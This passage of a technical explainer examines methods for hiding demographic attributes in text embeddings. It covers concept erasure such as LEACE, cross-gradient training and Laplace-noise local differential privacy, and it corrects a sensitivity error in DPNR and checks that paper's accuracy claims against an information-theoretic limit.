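Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part along the line joining the two groups' averages, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives the two groups the same average. He and colleagues explain that hiding an attribute with two values removes at most one direction, and that of all such edits, LEACE changes the embeddings least.

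Once both groups have the same average embedding, no linear attacker trained with a convex loss such as cross-entropy can get a lower average loss than a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same score. The attacker scores each embedding as u·E′ + b, so both groups also have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that average score, so giving everyone the average score does at least as well. There is no comparable proof for gradient reversal against any class of attacker.

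LEACE equalizes the group averages, but He and colleagues note that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other better than chance. LEACE also does not protect against nonlinear attackers. Suppose that on one axis women's embeddings are all at 0, while half of the men's are at −1 and half at +1. The averages are equal, so logistic regression makes the same guess for everyone, but a rule that answers "man" whenever the distance from 0 exceeds one half is always right. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that nonlinear predictors can still recover the attribute from real embeddings after linear erasure.

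Later methods widen the class of attackers. The table follows the comparison in *KINDER* (2026), itself a nonlinear eraser, and the methods' own descriptions.

| Method | How it works | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | Trains the encoder against an attacker | The co-trained one, without a guarantee |
| INLP | Repeats linear projection | Linear |
| LEACE | Edits by formula | Linear, with a proof |
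| QLEACE | Edits by formula | Linear and quadratic, with a proof |
| Kernelised erasure (KCE) | Plays a min-max game with nonlinear features | Those in the chosen family of functions |
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | Learns a projection that makes the groups' distributions match | Nonlinear in general |
| Obliviator | Alternates two optimisation steps that reduce nonlinear dependence | Nonlinear in general |

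The evidence for the general methods is experimental. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* called the problem largely open in 2025, and Simai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing nonlinear methods offered limited guarantees of complete removal. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports resistance to nonlinear attackers across several datasets and language models. It also measures how much main-task accuracy falls as more of the attribute is removed. Embeddings from more capable models gave a better trade-off, which the paper attributes to their keeping different kinds of information more separate.

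When the attribute and the main-task label are related, removing all information about the attribute limits how accurate any main-task classifier can be. Suppose again that 70% of women's reviews and 50% of men's give five stars, with equally many women and men. If an embedding carries no information about gender, any classifier that reads it must predict five stars at the same rate, r, for both groups. It then makes errors on at least |0.7 − r| of the women's reviews and |0.5 − r| of the men's. These add up to at least 0.2 whatever r is, so the classifier gets at least 10% of all reviews wrong. LEACE can escape this bound only because it leaves nonlinear traces of gender in the embedding. SPLINCE, a variant that He and colleagues examine, also blocks linear attackers but preserves the embedding's covariance with the main-task label.

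## Cross-gradient training: shifting inputs along another classifier's gradient

Gradient reversal tries to delete the private attribute from the embedding. Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, who introduced cross-gradient training in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (2018), argued against deleting such information. They wanted classifiers that work on data unlike the training data, such as characters in a new font or words spoken by a new speaker. They call each font or speaker a domain.

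"Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training" raises two objections to erasing domain information. First, that information can be useful, since a recogniser that can tell whose handwriting it is reading may read it better. Second, erasing it doesn't ensure that the network copes with new domains. If the last hidden layer contains only the network's predictions of the letter, a domain classifier reading that layer finds almost nothing, yet the earlier layers may still have learned rules that work only for the fonts in the training set.

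Cross-gradient training adds altered copies of training examples. For example, fonts differ in continuous features such as slant, so one could in principle change the slant of an image of an "A" and keep its label. Nobody has a formula for changing every such feature, so the method trains a domain classifier, which in this case predicts the font, and uses its gradient to find small changes that make an image look less like its own font.

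### The algorithm

The method trains a label classifier and a domain classifier with separate weights, θ_l and θ_d. Each training example has an input x, a label y and a domain d. Each training step has five stages.

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Shift each input so that its domain is harder to recognise: x_dom = x + s ∂L_dom(x, d)/∂x
3. Shift each original input so that its label is harder to recognise: x_lab = x + s ∂L_label(x, y)/∂x
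4. Update the label classifier on the original inputs and the domain-shifted ones: θ_l ← θ_l − μ ∂/∂θ_l [(1 − α) L_label(x, y) + α L_label(x_dom, y)]
5. Update the domain classifier on the original inputs and the label-shifted ones: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂/∂θ_d [(1 − α) L_dom(x, d) + α L_dom(x_lab, d)]

Stages 2 and 3 take gradients with respect to the input, not the weights, and the plus sign means each shift raises the loss. Stage 4 trains the label classifier to predict the same label after the shift has made the domain less obvious. Stage 5 trains the domain classifier to ignore changes in the label. Without stage 5, the domain classifier might rely on the shape of the letter, and stage 2 would then shift an "A" towards a "B" while keeping the label "A".

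The algorithm doesn't rescale the gradient, so each input moves by the step size s times the gradient's length. (Shankar and colleagues write s as ε, but it is unrelated to the privacy budget.) If the domain classifier is almost certain of the right domain, the gradient is close to zero and the input barely moves. The mixing weight α sets how much the shifted inputs count. With α = 0 the classifiers train normally, and with α = 0.5 the original and shifted inputs count equally. Each classifier can have its own s and α, but Shankar and colleagues used one α for both and chose it from five values between 0.1 and 0.9, based on accuracy on held-out domains.

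In cross-gradient training, the label classifier receives the domain classifier's internal features, g, as extra input, so the domain signal stays in the network by design.

The shift in stage 2 changes x, although its purpose is to change g. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each feature in g changes with each number in x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to g, so a small shift changes the domain features by about

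Δg = s J Jᵀ ∂L_dom/∂g.

The matrix J Jᵀ can alter the direction of the change but never reverse it, so to first order the shift never makes the domain easier to recognise.

### A worked example

Suppose handwritten letters are described by two features. The first is positive for the letter A and negative for B, and the second is positive for a writer whose letters slant right and negative for one whose letters slant left. The input is (1, 1), an "A" by the right-slanting writer. The domain classifier uses only the slant, with weights (0, 1). The label classifier should use only the first feature, but its weights are (1, 0.5) because the right-slanting writer happened to write more As in the training data.

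The domain classifier gives the right-slanting writer a probability of 0.731, so its gradient with respect to the input is (0.731 − 1) × (0, 1) = (0, −0.269). With s = 5, the shifted input is

x_dom = (1, 1 − 1.345) = (1, −0.345).

The letter feature is unchanged, but the slant now leans slightly left. The label classifier's probability for "A" falls from 0.818 on the original input to 0.696 on the shifted one because the classifier relies on the slant.

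The label classifier's own gradient is (0.818 − 1) × (1, 0.5) = (−0.182, −0.091), which gives x_lab = (0.088, 0.544). This shift mostly removes the letter feature. The table shows, in multiples of μ, how much one update on this example raises each of the label classifier's weights when α = 0.5.

| Training inputs for the label classifier | Rise in letter weight | Rise in slant weight |
|---|---|---|
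| Original only | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Original and x_dom (another classifier's gradient) | 0.243 | 0.039 |
| Original and x_lab (its own gradient) | 0.109 | 0.203 |

Training on an input shifted along the other classifier's gradient moves the classifier towards the letter feature, while shifting the input along the classifier's own gradient moves it towards slant, because that shift damages the letter feature more. A full batch would also contain left-slanting As, which lower the slant weight whether or not the inputs are shifted, so the figures show only how the choice of gradient changes the update on one example.

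Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, uses a similar two-feature example. One feature has the same relation to the label in every domain, while the other's relation to the label changes and even reverses between domains. Ordinary training uses both features and fails on a new domain, while cross-gradient training finds a boundary closer to the one that uses only the stable feature.

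### Where the method helps

Shankar and colleagues compared crossed shifts with shifts along the label classifier's own gradient. On new fonts, accuracy was 68.5% with ordinary training, 71.4% with own-gradient shifts and 72.6% with crossed shifts. On handwriting by new writers, it was 82.5%, 86.3% and 88.6%. A network trained to erase the domain reached 68.9% on fonts and 83.8% on handwriting. Own-gradient shifts gave most of the gain over ordinary training, and crossing added one or two points.

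The gain shrank as training covered more domains. On spoken commands, cross-gradient training added 2.3 points over ordinary training with 40 speakers and 0.9 with 100. With 1,000 speakers it scored 0.4 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. On digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees, it did best when the missing angle lay between angles seen in training. When the missing angle was at either extreme, it did worse than shifting inputs along the classifier's own gradient. Piratla explains that the method searches only a small neighbourhood around each example, so it cannot generalise far beyond its training domains.

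Cross-gradient training is a poor fit for demographic privacy. When a dataset records two genders, as the Trustpilot reviews do, both appear in the training set, so the classifier has no unseen gender to generalise to.

### The transfer to privacy

Plant and colleagues replaced the domain with the private attribute and the label with the review's rating, so the domain classifier became the attacker. They reasoned that a model could learn a generalised version of the private information that doesn't directly identify the author's group, while keeping the information the main task needs. They set the step size to 5 and α to 0.5.

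Their 2022 preprint describes the procedure in three ways that don't match. The table shows which gradient shifts the extra training inputs in each.

| Description | Main classifier's inputs | Attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, Shankar and colleagues | Attacker's (domain) gradient | Main classifier's (label) gradient |
| Prose in the preprint | Attacker's gradient | No shift mentioned |
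| Pseudocode in the preprint | Its own gradient | Its own gradient |
| Experimental set-up in the preprint | Attacker's gradient | Attacker's gradient |

As printed, the pseudocode trains each classifier on inputs shifted along its own gradient, rather than the other classifier's, to make them harder for it to classify. Shankar and colleagues used this method as a baseline. It is known as adversarial-example training and is usually used to make a classifier robust to small, deliberate changes in its input.

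The difference may be a slip in notation. Both papers name a shifted batch after the loss that produced it, but the original trains the other classifier on that batch, whereas the preprint's pseudocode trains the same one. Swapping two symbols in the last two lines of the pseudocode would restore the original algorithm. It is unclear from the preprint which version produced its results, and its description of the experiments matches neither. Plant and colleagues published a journal version in *Computer Speech and Language* in 2025, and its pseudocode may differ from the preprint's.

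This choice affects how to interpret the attacker scores. In both the pseudocode and the experimental set-up, the attacker trains on inputs shifted to raise its own loss. In the example above, its training data would place the right-slanting writer at both 1 and −0.345 on the slant axis, and the left-slanting writer at both −1 and 0.345. The shifted inputs contradict the originals, so the attacker learns to make less confident predictions. A low score could therefore reflect the attacker's training rather than the embedding. On the English reviews, every attacker in the cross-gradient runs scored exactly the same as a constant predictor would.

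### When the attribute and the label coincide

Shankar and colleagues state that their method reduces to traditional adversarial training when label and domain are completely correlated. For example, if every "A" in the training set came from one writer and every "B" from the other, the label and domain classifiers would be learning the same task. If they also had the same design, starting weights and settings, they would stay identical after every update, and x_dom would always equal x_lab. Each classifier would then be training on inputs shifted along its own gradient, as in traditional adversarial training.

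"Adversarial training" here must therefore mean training on shifted inputs. Plant and colleagues repeat the claim after their pseudocode, at the end of a passage on adversarial methods that begins with gradient reversal, so a reader may think the phrase means gradient reversal. That reading is wrong because cross-gradient training doesn't reverse gradients at any level of correlation. Plant and colleagues also weaken "completely" correlated to "highly" correlated, which is wrong because the two classifiers' gradients generally differ once some examples break the link between attribute and label.

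Privacy is also hopeless under complete correlation, since anyone who knows the rating then knows the attribute. Shankar and colleagues accept that removing the domain signal should work well when label and domain are unrelated. They designed their method for the cases in between, where the domain signal is partly useful for the main task. A defender hiding an attribute that has little to do with the rating has less reason to keep its signal.

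### What it can hide in a released embedding

Cross-gradient training updates two classifiers, and it shifts inputs only during training. If x is the vector that the user's device sends to the server, the method does not change it, so an eavesdropper who trains a new attack model on those vectors will do as well as if there were no defence.

The device could gain some protection by sending an internal layer of the main classifier instead. Training on x_dom makes that classifier rely less on the features the attacker uses, so its later layers may carry less of them. In the worked example, a device that released only the label classifier's score would reveal less about slant after the crossed update than after an ordinary one. This would be a by-product, because no term in the loss penalises a layer for carrying the attribute. A feature that matters less to the final answer can also survive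 in the hidden layers, as race did in the tests by Han and colleagues.

Cross-gradient training could also expose the attribute instead of hiding it. In Plant and colleagues' network, the main classifier and the attacker both read the output of two shared layers. If the attacker's loss also updates those layers, its gradient is not reversed, so it trains them to make the attribute easier to predict. On their multilingual reviews, the country attackers did score higher after cross-gradient training than with no defence, although Plant and colleagues suggest that extra noise had pushed the languages further apart.

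If the device instead sent the shifted vector, x_dom, an attacker could still infer the attribute, because the shift depends on the attribute's true value and its direction can reveal that value. In the example, right-slanting writing moves from 1 to −0.345 on the slant axis, and left-slanting writing moves from −1 to 0.345. The original domain classifier is now wrong about both writers, but a new attacker trained on the shifted vectors can reverse the rule and be right every time.

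Other researchers seem to have rarely used cross-gradient training for privacy. The one later application that is easy to find is in a doctoral thesis by the same first author, *Privacy preserving methods for Natural Language Processing* (Plant, 2025). The thesis includes cross-gradient training and gradient reversal among its adversarial defences for language models.

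## Local differential privacy: Laplace noise on the embedding

The other family of defences adds random noise. It is based on differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. A trusted curator publishes statistics with enough noise that adding or removing one person's record barely changes them. Someone who sends an embedding to a server has no such curator, so text embeddings need the local version.

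### The guarantee

A randomised procedure M is ε-locally differentially private if, for every two texts x and x′ and every output o,

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = o].

When the output is a list of real numbers, Pr stands for probability density. The bound also holds with the two texts swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the output is independent of the text and therefore useless. At ε = 0.1 no output is more than 1.105 times as likely under one text as under another, and at ε = 8 the limit is 2,981 times.

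Anything an eavesdropper computes from o depends on the text only through o, so no computation can raise the ratio above e^ε. Because of this post-processing property, the guarantee also covers attackers that are newly trained, larger or not yet invented.

### The Laplace mechanism

Suppose a device has to send one number between 0 and 1. It adds a random number r from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

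(1/2b) × e^(−|r|/b).

The scale b is the average size of the noise. If the true number is 0, the density of the output o is proportional to e^(−|o|/b), and if it is 1, to e^(−|o−1|/b). The ratio of these densities is at most e^(1/b), so b = 1/ε meets the definition.

For a vector, the device adds independent noise to every coordinate. The ratios for the separate coordinates then multiply, which means that their exponents add. The total exponent is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors, divided by b. That sum is the L1 distance, and the sensitivity Δ is the largest L1 distance between the vectors of any two texts. The Laplace mechanism therefore uses noise of scale

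b = Δ/ε.

An encoder's raw output has no fixed limits, so the sensitivity Δ is unbounded until the device rescales the vector. The rescaling method determines how much noise the mechanism needs.

### DPNR

In *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, Lyu, He and Li (2020) applied the mechanism to BERT and named the result DPNR. The server trains an encoder and a main classifier, then sends the encoder to users. For each text, the user's device takes four steps.

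1. It blanks out a fraction μ of the words, chosen at random or by the user.
2. It runs the encoder on what is left and obtains a vector x.
3. It scales the vector to the range from 0 to 1: x ← (x − min x) / (max x − min x), where min x and max x are the smallest and largest numbers in that vector.
4. It adds an independent draw from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to every number and sends the result.

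A classifier trained only on clean embeddings would do badly on noisy ones. The server therefore adds noise of the same scale during training and updates both the encoder and the classifier on the main-task loss. This lets the encoder learn to produce vectors that stay useful for the main task after noise is added.

Lyu and colleagues proved that the word dropout in step 1 tightens the guarantee. They count two texts as neighbours if they differ by a single word. With probability μ the dropout removes that word, and the two texts become identical. Otherwise the factor e^ε applies. The combined budget is

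ε′ = ln[(1 − μ)e^ε + μ],

which turns ε = 1 into 0.62 at μ = 0.5. On a collection of blog posts, accuracy on the main task fell from 97.1% with no defence to 91.0% at that setting, and to 82.9% when the device dropped 80% of the words.

The theorem does little for demographic privacy. A review by a man and a review by a woman usually differ in most of their words. If two texts have no words in common, they still differ after dropout unless it removes every word, so the theorem offers no reduction for such a pair.

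### An error of a factor of 768

Step 4 uses noise of scale 1/ε, which is correct if the sensitivity is 1. Lyu and colleagues argued that it is, because no number in the scaled vector can change by more than 1. Maheshwari and colleagues pointed out that the Laplace mechanism needs the distance between whole vectors. With D numbers, two scaled vectors could be

[0, 1, 1, …, 1] and [1, 0, 0, …, 0].

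Each of the D coordinates differs by 1, so the L1 distance between the two embeddings is D. The noise is therefore D times too small for the stated budget ε, and the true guarantee is Dε. BERT-base embeddings have 768 coordinates, so a stated ε of 0.1 can mean a true ε as high as 76.8.

A typical pair of vectors is closer together than the worst pair, but if the scaled numbers were spread evenly over the range, the average distance would still be 768/3 = 256, which puts the exponent at 25.6 for a stated budget of 0.1. Dropout does not restore the guarantee either. At large budgets ε′ approaches ε + ln(1 − μ), so dropping half the words lowers a true budget of 768 only to 767.3.

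The practice of limiting each number to a fixed range came from a 2015 paper by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, who did scale their noise by the number of values they sent. Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia repeated the mistake of omitting this scaling in *CAPE*, a combined scheme from 2021, and later published corrected results. Another text system, ADePT, made a different mistake by scaling its Laplace noise to the Euclidean distance between vectors, which can be smaller than the L1 distance by a factor of √D.

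### The fix and its proof

Maheshwari and colleagues divide the vector by the sum of its absolute values, so that those values add up to 1, and then add noise of scale 2/ε:

M(x) = E(x)/‖E(x)‖₁ + noise, each coordinate from Lap(2/ε).

Write u and u′ for the normalised vectors of two texts. Each has L1 length 1, so by the triangle inequality the distance between them is at most 1 + 1 = 2. For any output o, the ratio of the two densities is

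∏ exp(−ε|o_d − u_d|/2) / exp(−ε|o_d − u′_d|/2)

= exp( (ε/2) Σ (|o_d − u′_d| − |o_d − u_d|) )

≤ exp( (ε/2) Σ |u_d − u′_d| )

≤ exp( (ε/2) × 2 ) = e^ε.

The first equality holds because the noise is independent across coordinates. The next line applies the triangle inequality to each coordinate, and the last uses the fact that the distance is at most 2. No step depends on what the encoder does, so the proof covers any encoder.

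DPNR could instead have kept its scaling to the range from 0 to 1 and raised the noise scale to 768/ε. This works as well as L1 normalisation for information spread evenly over all the coordinates, because the largest possible shift in a coordinate is ε/768 times the noise scale under both. If the encoder concentrates information in one coordinate, L1 normalisation lets that coordinate move from −1 to 1, which is ε times the noise scale, while DPNR's scaling still limits the shift to ε/768 times the noise scale.

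### What ε bounds

Suppose that half of all authors are women and an attacker has received the vector o. The density of o given a female author is an average over the texts women write, and likewise for men. Since the inequality in the definition holds for every pair of texts, it also holds for the averages. By Bayes' rule with equal starting odds, the odds that the author is a woman are at most e^ε to 1, and the same limit applies to a man. The attacker's chance of being right is therefore at most

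e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

*The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023) gives an equivalent form, due to Wasserman and Zhou. If p is the rate at which the attacker misclassifies men as women and q the rate at which it misclassifies women as men, then p + e^ε q ≥ 1 and e^ε p + q ≥ 1. Adding the inequalities shows that the average error, (p + q)/2, is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is the same bound.

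| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible accuracy on a balanced binary attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An attacker can reach this ceiling. A device could send only a gender label that is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and wrong otherwise. This would satisfy the definition, and an attacker who trusted the label would guess correctly with the same probability. Survey researchers have used this method, called randomised response, since 1965.

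To hold leakage below 5 percentage points, a designer needs ε = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) proposes setting budgets this way, from the attacker's tolerable gain, because no value of ε is small enough in general. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) have the data holder decide how far a release may raise an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive, then convert that limit into ε. They work with databases, but the conversion applies directly to a noisy embedding. If the odds may at most double, ε is ln 2, or 0.69, and an attacker guessing a balanced attribute is right at most two times in three. They note that the literature recommends ε below 1 and that practitioners often exceed it.

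Suppose the more common of two classes has share p. If ε is below ln(p/(1 − p)), the bound prevents any output from shifting the odds enough to make the other class the better guess, so no attacker can be more accurate than one that always guesses the more common class. This threshold is 1.13 for the country labels in the English Trustpilot reviews, where 75.5% come from one country, and 0.15 for gender, where the larger class makes up 53.7%.

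The same ceiling applies to the main classifier, because the definition treats all information alike, whether or not the server should have it. At ε = 1, no classifier can be right more than 73.1% of the time on a balanced two-way rating. This is the main reason text researchers end up with budgets so large that they guarantee almost no privacy.

### Many texts by one author

The guarantee covers one released vector, but an author's gender is the same in every text they write. If an eavesdropper collects n vectors with independent noise, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the privacy budgets add. At ε = 0.1 per review, ten reviews have a total budget of 1 and eighty have a total budget of 8. With ten reviews, the ceiling on the eavesdropper's accuracy in guessing a balanced binary attribute rises from 52.5% to 73.1%.

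Adding up the budgets of separate texts gives a safe but pessimistic estimate of the total leak. The device that sends a noisy gender label is right 52.5% of the time. An attacker who takes the majority of ten labels is right about 56% of the time. With a hundred labels, the attacker is right about 69% of the time, although the summed budget of 10 would allow near-certainty. The leak still grows with every text, so any fixed budget per text will eventually fail to protect a user who posts for years.

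The same arithmetic makes published budgets hard to compare. Some private text-rewriting systems set ε per word and others per sentence. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* that with a per-word ε, a sentence of n word-pieces has a total budget of nε, so the same published figure can mean very different amounts of protection.

### Why noise can hide an attribute when the bound is empty

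At ε = 10, an attacker can be right 99.995% of the time without violating the guarantee. Noise at that level can still hide a lot, because the corrected mechanism preserves information better when it is concentrated in a few coordinates.

Every normalised vector has total length 1. Suppose the main task is to tell good reviews from bad ones, and the encoder has learned to put all of that length on the first coordinate, +1 for good and −1 for bad. At ε = 10 the noise has scale 0.2. It flips the sign of that coordinate only when it exceeds 1 in the opposite direction, which happens with probability ½e^−5, or about 0.3%.

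Now suppose that a vector of 768 numbers encodes only gender, spread evenly, so that every coordinate is +1/768 for women and −1/768 for men. The sign of any one noisy coordinate is right 50.3% of the time. An attacker who adds up all 768 coordinates gets +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.8, and is right 55.1% of the time. The best attack is to count signs, which is right 57.2% of the time. The table gives these accuracies, in per cent, for other privacy budgets.

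| ε | Ceiling for any encoder | Signal on one coordinate | Spread signal, best attacker | Spread signal, linear attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| 8 | 99.97 | 99.1 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 99.995 | 99.7 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| 20 | over 99.99 | over 99.99 | 64.1 | 60.1 |

Training with noise leads an encoder to concentrate the information the main task needs in fewer coordinates. Gender isn't concentrated this way, so the noise hides it. A frozen embedding cannot adapt. If an off-the-shelf model spreads sentiment over hundreds of coordinates, the noise will hide sentiment as thoroughly as gender. The remedy is to put trainable layers between the frozen model and the noise, as Maheshwari and colleagues did with two layers for tweets and three for biographies.

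This kind of protection depends on the encoder and is not part of the differential-privacy guarantee. If gender helps to predict the rating, training may put gender on a strong coordinate too. The server could also do this deliberately, because in DPNR's scheme the untrusted server trains the encoder that users run. An encoder built to put gender on one coordinate would let the server read gender correctly 99.7% of the time at ε = 10, even with the mechanism working as designed.

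Measurements agree with the calculation. Maheshwari and colleagues tried privacy budgets from 8 to 20 and trained a fresh two-layer attacker on the finished embeddings. With corrected noise and without adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on race in tweets fell from 86.6% to 66.3%, where guessing scores 50%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 71.5%. On biographies, the attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 75.9% to 62.2%, and occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.9%. The 66.3% figure comes from the fairest model within one point of the best validation accuracy. With the most accurate model, the attacker reached 71.8%.

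Privacy auditing is a research field that studies the gap between a formal budget and an actual attack. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the method, which uses repeated attacks to estimate a lower bound on the budget. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues audited six systems that rewrite texts. Their attacker sees a rewritten text and two candidate originals and must pick the right one. If it succeeds with probability a, the bound above implies a budget of at least ln(a/(1 − a)).

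Two of the systems, ADePT and DP-BART, add noise to a sentence's embedding and decode the result back into words. Their privacy budgets, when measured from the rewritten text, stayed close to 0 at stated budgets of up to 2,500. But when the attacker compared the noisy embedding with the original, it picked the right text almost every time once the noise was light enough. The decoder had removed information that was still in the noisy embedding, which is what an eavesdropper would intercept in the scenario here.

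Recent work makes the noise trainable. El Zein and Henderson (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, add a layer on top of BERT that predicts, for each word-piece, an average vector and how much each of its numbers should vary. The device shares a sample drawn from these distributions. Training penalises the information the sample carries and rewards accuracy on the task, so the layer learns to add more noise where the task needs less precision. They removed the usual shortcut connection around this layer because it would have carried the clean embedding past the noise.

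The learned noise gives a weaker assurance of privacy. Maheshwari and colleagues prove their bound for every possible text, whereas El Zein and Henderson report the largest difference they found between the output distributions of texts in their data. An unusual text outside that set could therefore be easier to recognise.

### Testing DPNR's accuracy figures

DPNR's main-task accuracy looks too high for the noise the paper describes. Lyu and colleagues predicted ratings for American Trustpilot reviews, and topics for news articles (four topics) and blog posts (ten topics, assigned by a topic model). The table gives main-task accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs without word dropout. The second and third columns give the noise scale and the budget after correcting the sensitivity.

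| Stated ε | Noise scale | Corrected ε | Reviews | News | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | none | 85.53 | 78.75 | 97.07 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3,840 | 85.87 | 79.59 | 96.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 768 | 85.36 | 79.36 | 96.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 384 | 85.52 | 79.71 | 96.84 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76.8 | 85.52 | 80.78 | 96.39 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 38.4 | 85.65 | 80.87 | 96.69 |
| Constant predictor | – | – | 79.40 | 57.79 | 34.16 |

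The noise grows a hundredfold from the second row to the sixth, but accuracy shows no relationship to it. At ε = 0.05, the embedding values lie between 0 and 1 while the noise averages 20 in magnitude. Lyu and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that BERT resists noise because it was trained to repair damaged text and because it rescales its internal values at every layer.

We can test that explanation against a limit from information theory, because it holds for every encoder and every classifier. The limit is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information.

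Consider first how much the noisy vector can convey. Compare the distribution of one noisy coordinate with the distribution it would have if its true value were always ½. For two Laplace distributions of scale b whose centres are a distance d apart, the standard measure of difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

d/b + e^(−d/b) − 1, which is at most d²/(2b²).

The true value lies between 0 and 1, so d is at most ½. The information that one coordinate conveys cannot exceed the largest such divergence, which at b = 20 is

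0.25 / (2 × 400) = 0.0003125 nats.

The noise is independent across coordinates, so the whole vector conveys at most the sum, 768 × 0.0003125 = 0.24 nats.

Next comes the amount that 96.69% accuracy requires. Anyone guessing blog topics without seeing the vector is right at most q = 34.16% of the time. To be right a fraction a of the time, a classifier needs at least

a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

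nats of information. With a = 0.9669 this is 1.006 − 0.099 = 0.907 nats, nearly four times what the noise lets through. Solving the same formula for 0.24 nats gives a ceiling of about 68% on the accuracy of any classifier.

The noise or the vector must therefore have differed from the description. BERT's robustness cannot explain the result, because no encoder can exceed the limit. Only the blog result at the strictest setting contradicts the limit. The review and news accuracies at ε = 0.05 require only 0.01 and 0.12 nats. At ε = 0.1 the blog result requires 0.90 nats and the limit is 0.96, so the result would be possible only with an almost perfect code.

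The contradiction would disappear if the experiments differed from the description in one of several ways. The noise may have been smaller than 1/ε, or absent when the team measured accuracy. The team may also have added noise to the vector BERT computes for each word-piece instead of to a single vector for the whole text. The instructions published with the code for *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* specify a base-size BERT model, a maximum of 128 word-pieces per text and a choice of Laplace or Gaussian noise, but not the scale of the noise or where it is added. With 128 vectors, the information limit would be about 31 nats, enough for any of the tasks, but the sensitivity would also be 128 times larger, so a stated ε of 0.05 would correspond to an actual ε of about 4,900.

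Lyu and colleagues reported the attacker's accuracy against DPNR as an average over age and gender. On blog posts it was 66.1% without noise and 50.3% with noise at ε = 0.05, while always guessing the most common class scores 53.0%. On reviews the three figures were 65.3%, 61.6% and 63.6%. In both cases the attacker trained with noise did worse than the constant guess. It had fitted the noise in its training examples, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what a better attacker could recover. If the noise had been as described, it would have protected the vector in practice, but without a meaningful guarantee. Even if the encoder used every coordinate to encode a balanced binary attribute, with 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the best attacker would reach only about 76% accuracy.

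Later experiments with corrected noise found a large drop in accuracy. Plant and colleagues ran BERT on British Trustpilot reviews with L1 normalisation and noise of scale 2/ε. At ε = 0.1, with noise alone, accuracy on the rating fell from about 82% to 74.4%, and the F1 from about 0.77 to 0.635. The F1 formula for a classifier that always predicts the same class, 2p²/(1 + p), gives 0.635 at accuracy p = 0.744, so the main classifier's predictions almost certainly no longer depended on the embedding.

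The bound explains why. If 74.4% of reviews share one rating, the odds in favour of that rating are 2.9 to 1, and no classifier can beat the constant predictor until ε exceeds ln 2.9, or 1.07. Below that budget, no change to the encoder or the training can help. Plant and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 1 in runs that included an adversary. Accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 74.9%, and each F1 again matched a constant predictor.

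The paper's appendix keeps the original results, which used noise of scale 1/ε without L1 normalisation, and two of its tables conflict. For the scheme with an adversary at ε = 0.1, tested against a gender attacker, rating accuracy is 74.9% in one table and 84.6% in the other. The undefended baselines also differ (82.0% and 87.3%), so the two tables probably come from different set-ups. The second table also reports 84.7% at ε = 0.01, where the noise has a scale of 100. If the most common rating had the same share there, that accuracy would need 0.031 nats of information, but a vector of 768 numbers with that much noise could convey at most 0.0096.

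## Metric differential privacy: replacing words with noisy neighbours

Local differential privacy protects every pair of texts equally, so a laptop review must be as hard to distinguish from a hotel review as from another laptop review. Metric differential privacy, which Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues defined in 2013, allows weaker protection for inputs that are further apart. An early use was location data, where a phone might hide its user's street but not their city. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) calls metric differential privacy the predominant notion of privacy for methods that randomise individual words.

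### The definition and its ε

A randomised procedure M satisfies metric differential privacy for a distance d if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every output o,

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^(ε d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = o].

Local differential privacy is the special case of metric differential privacy in which any two different inputs are at distance 1. In general, the exponent in the privacy guarantee is ε times the distance between the inputs, so ε can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the distances. Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing ε by ten leaves the procedure unchanged but makes the privacy budget look ten times stricter.

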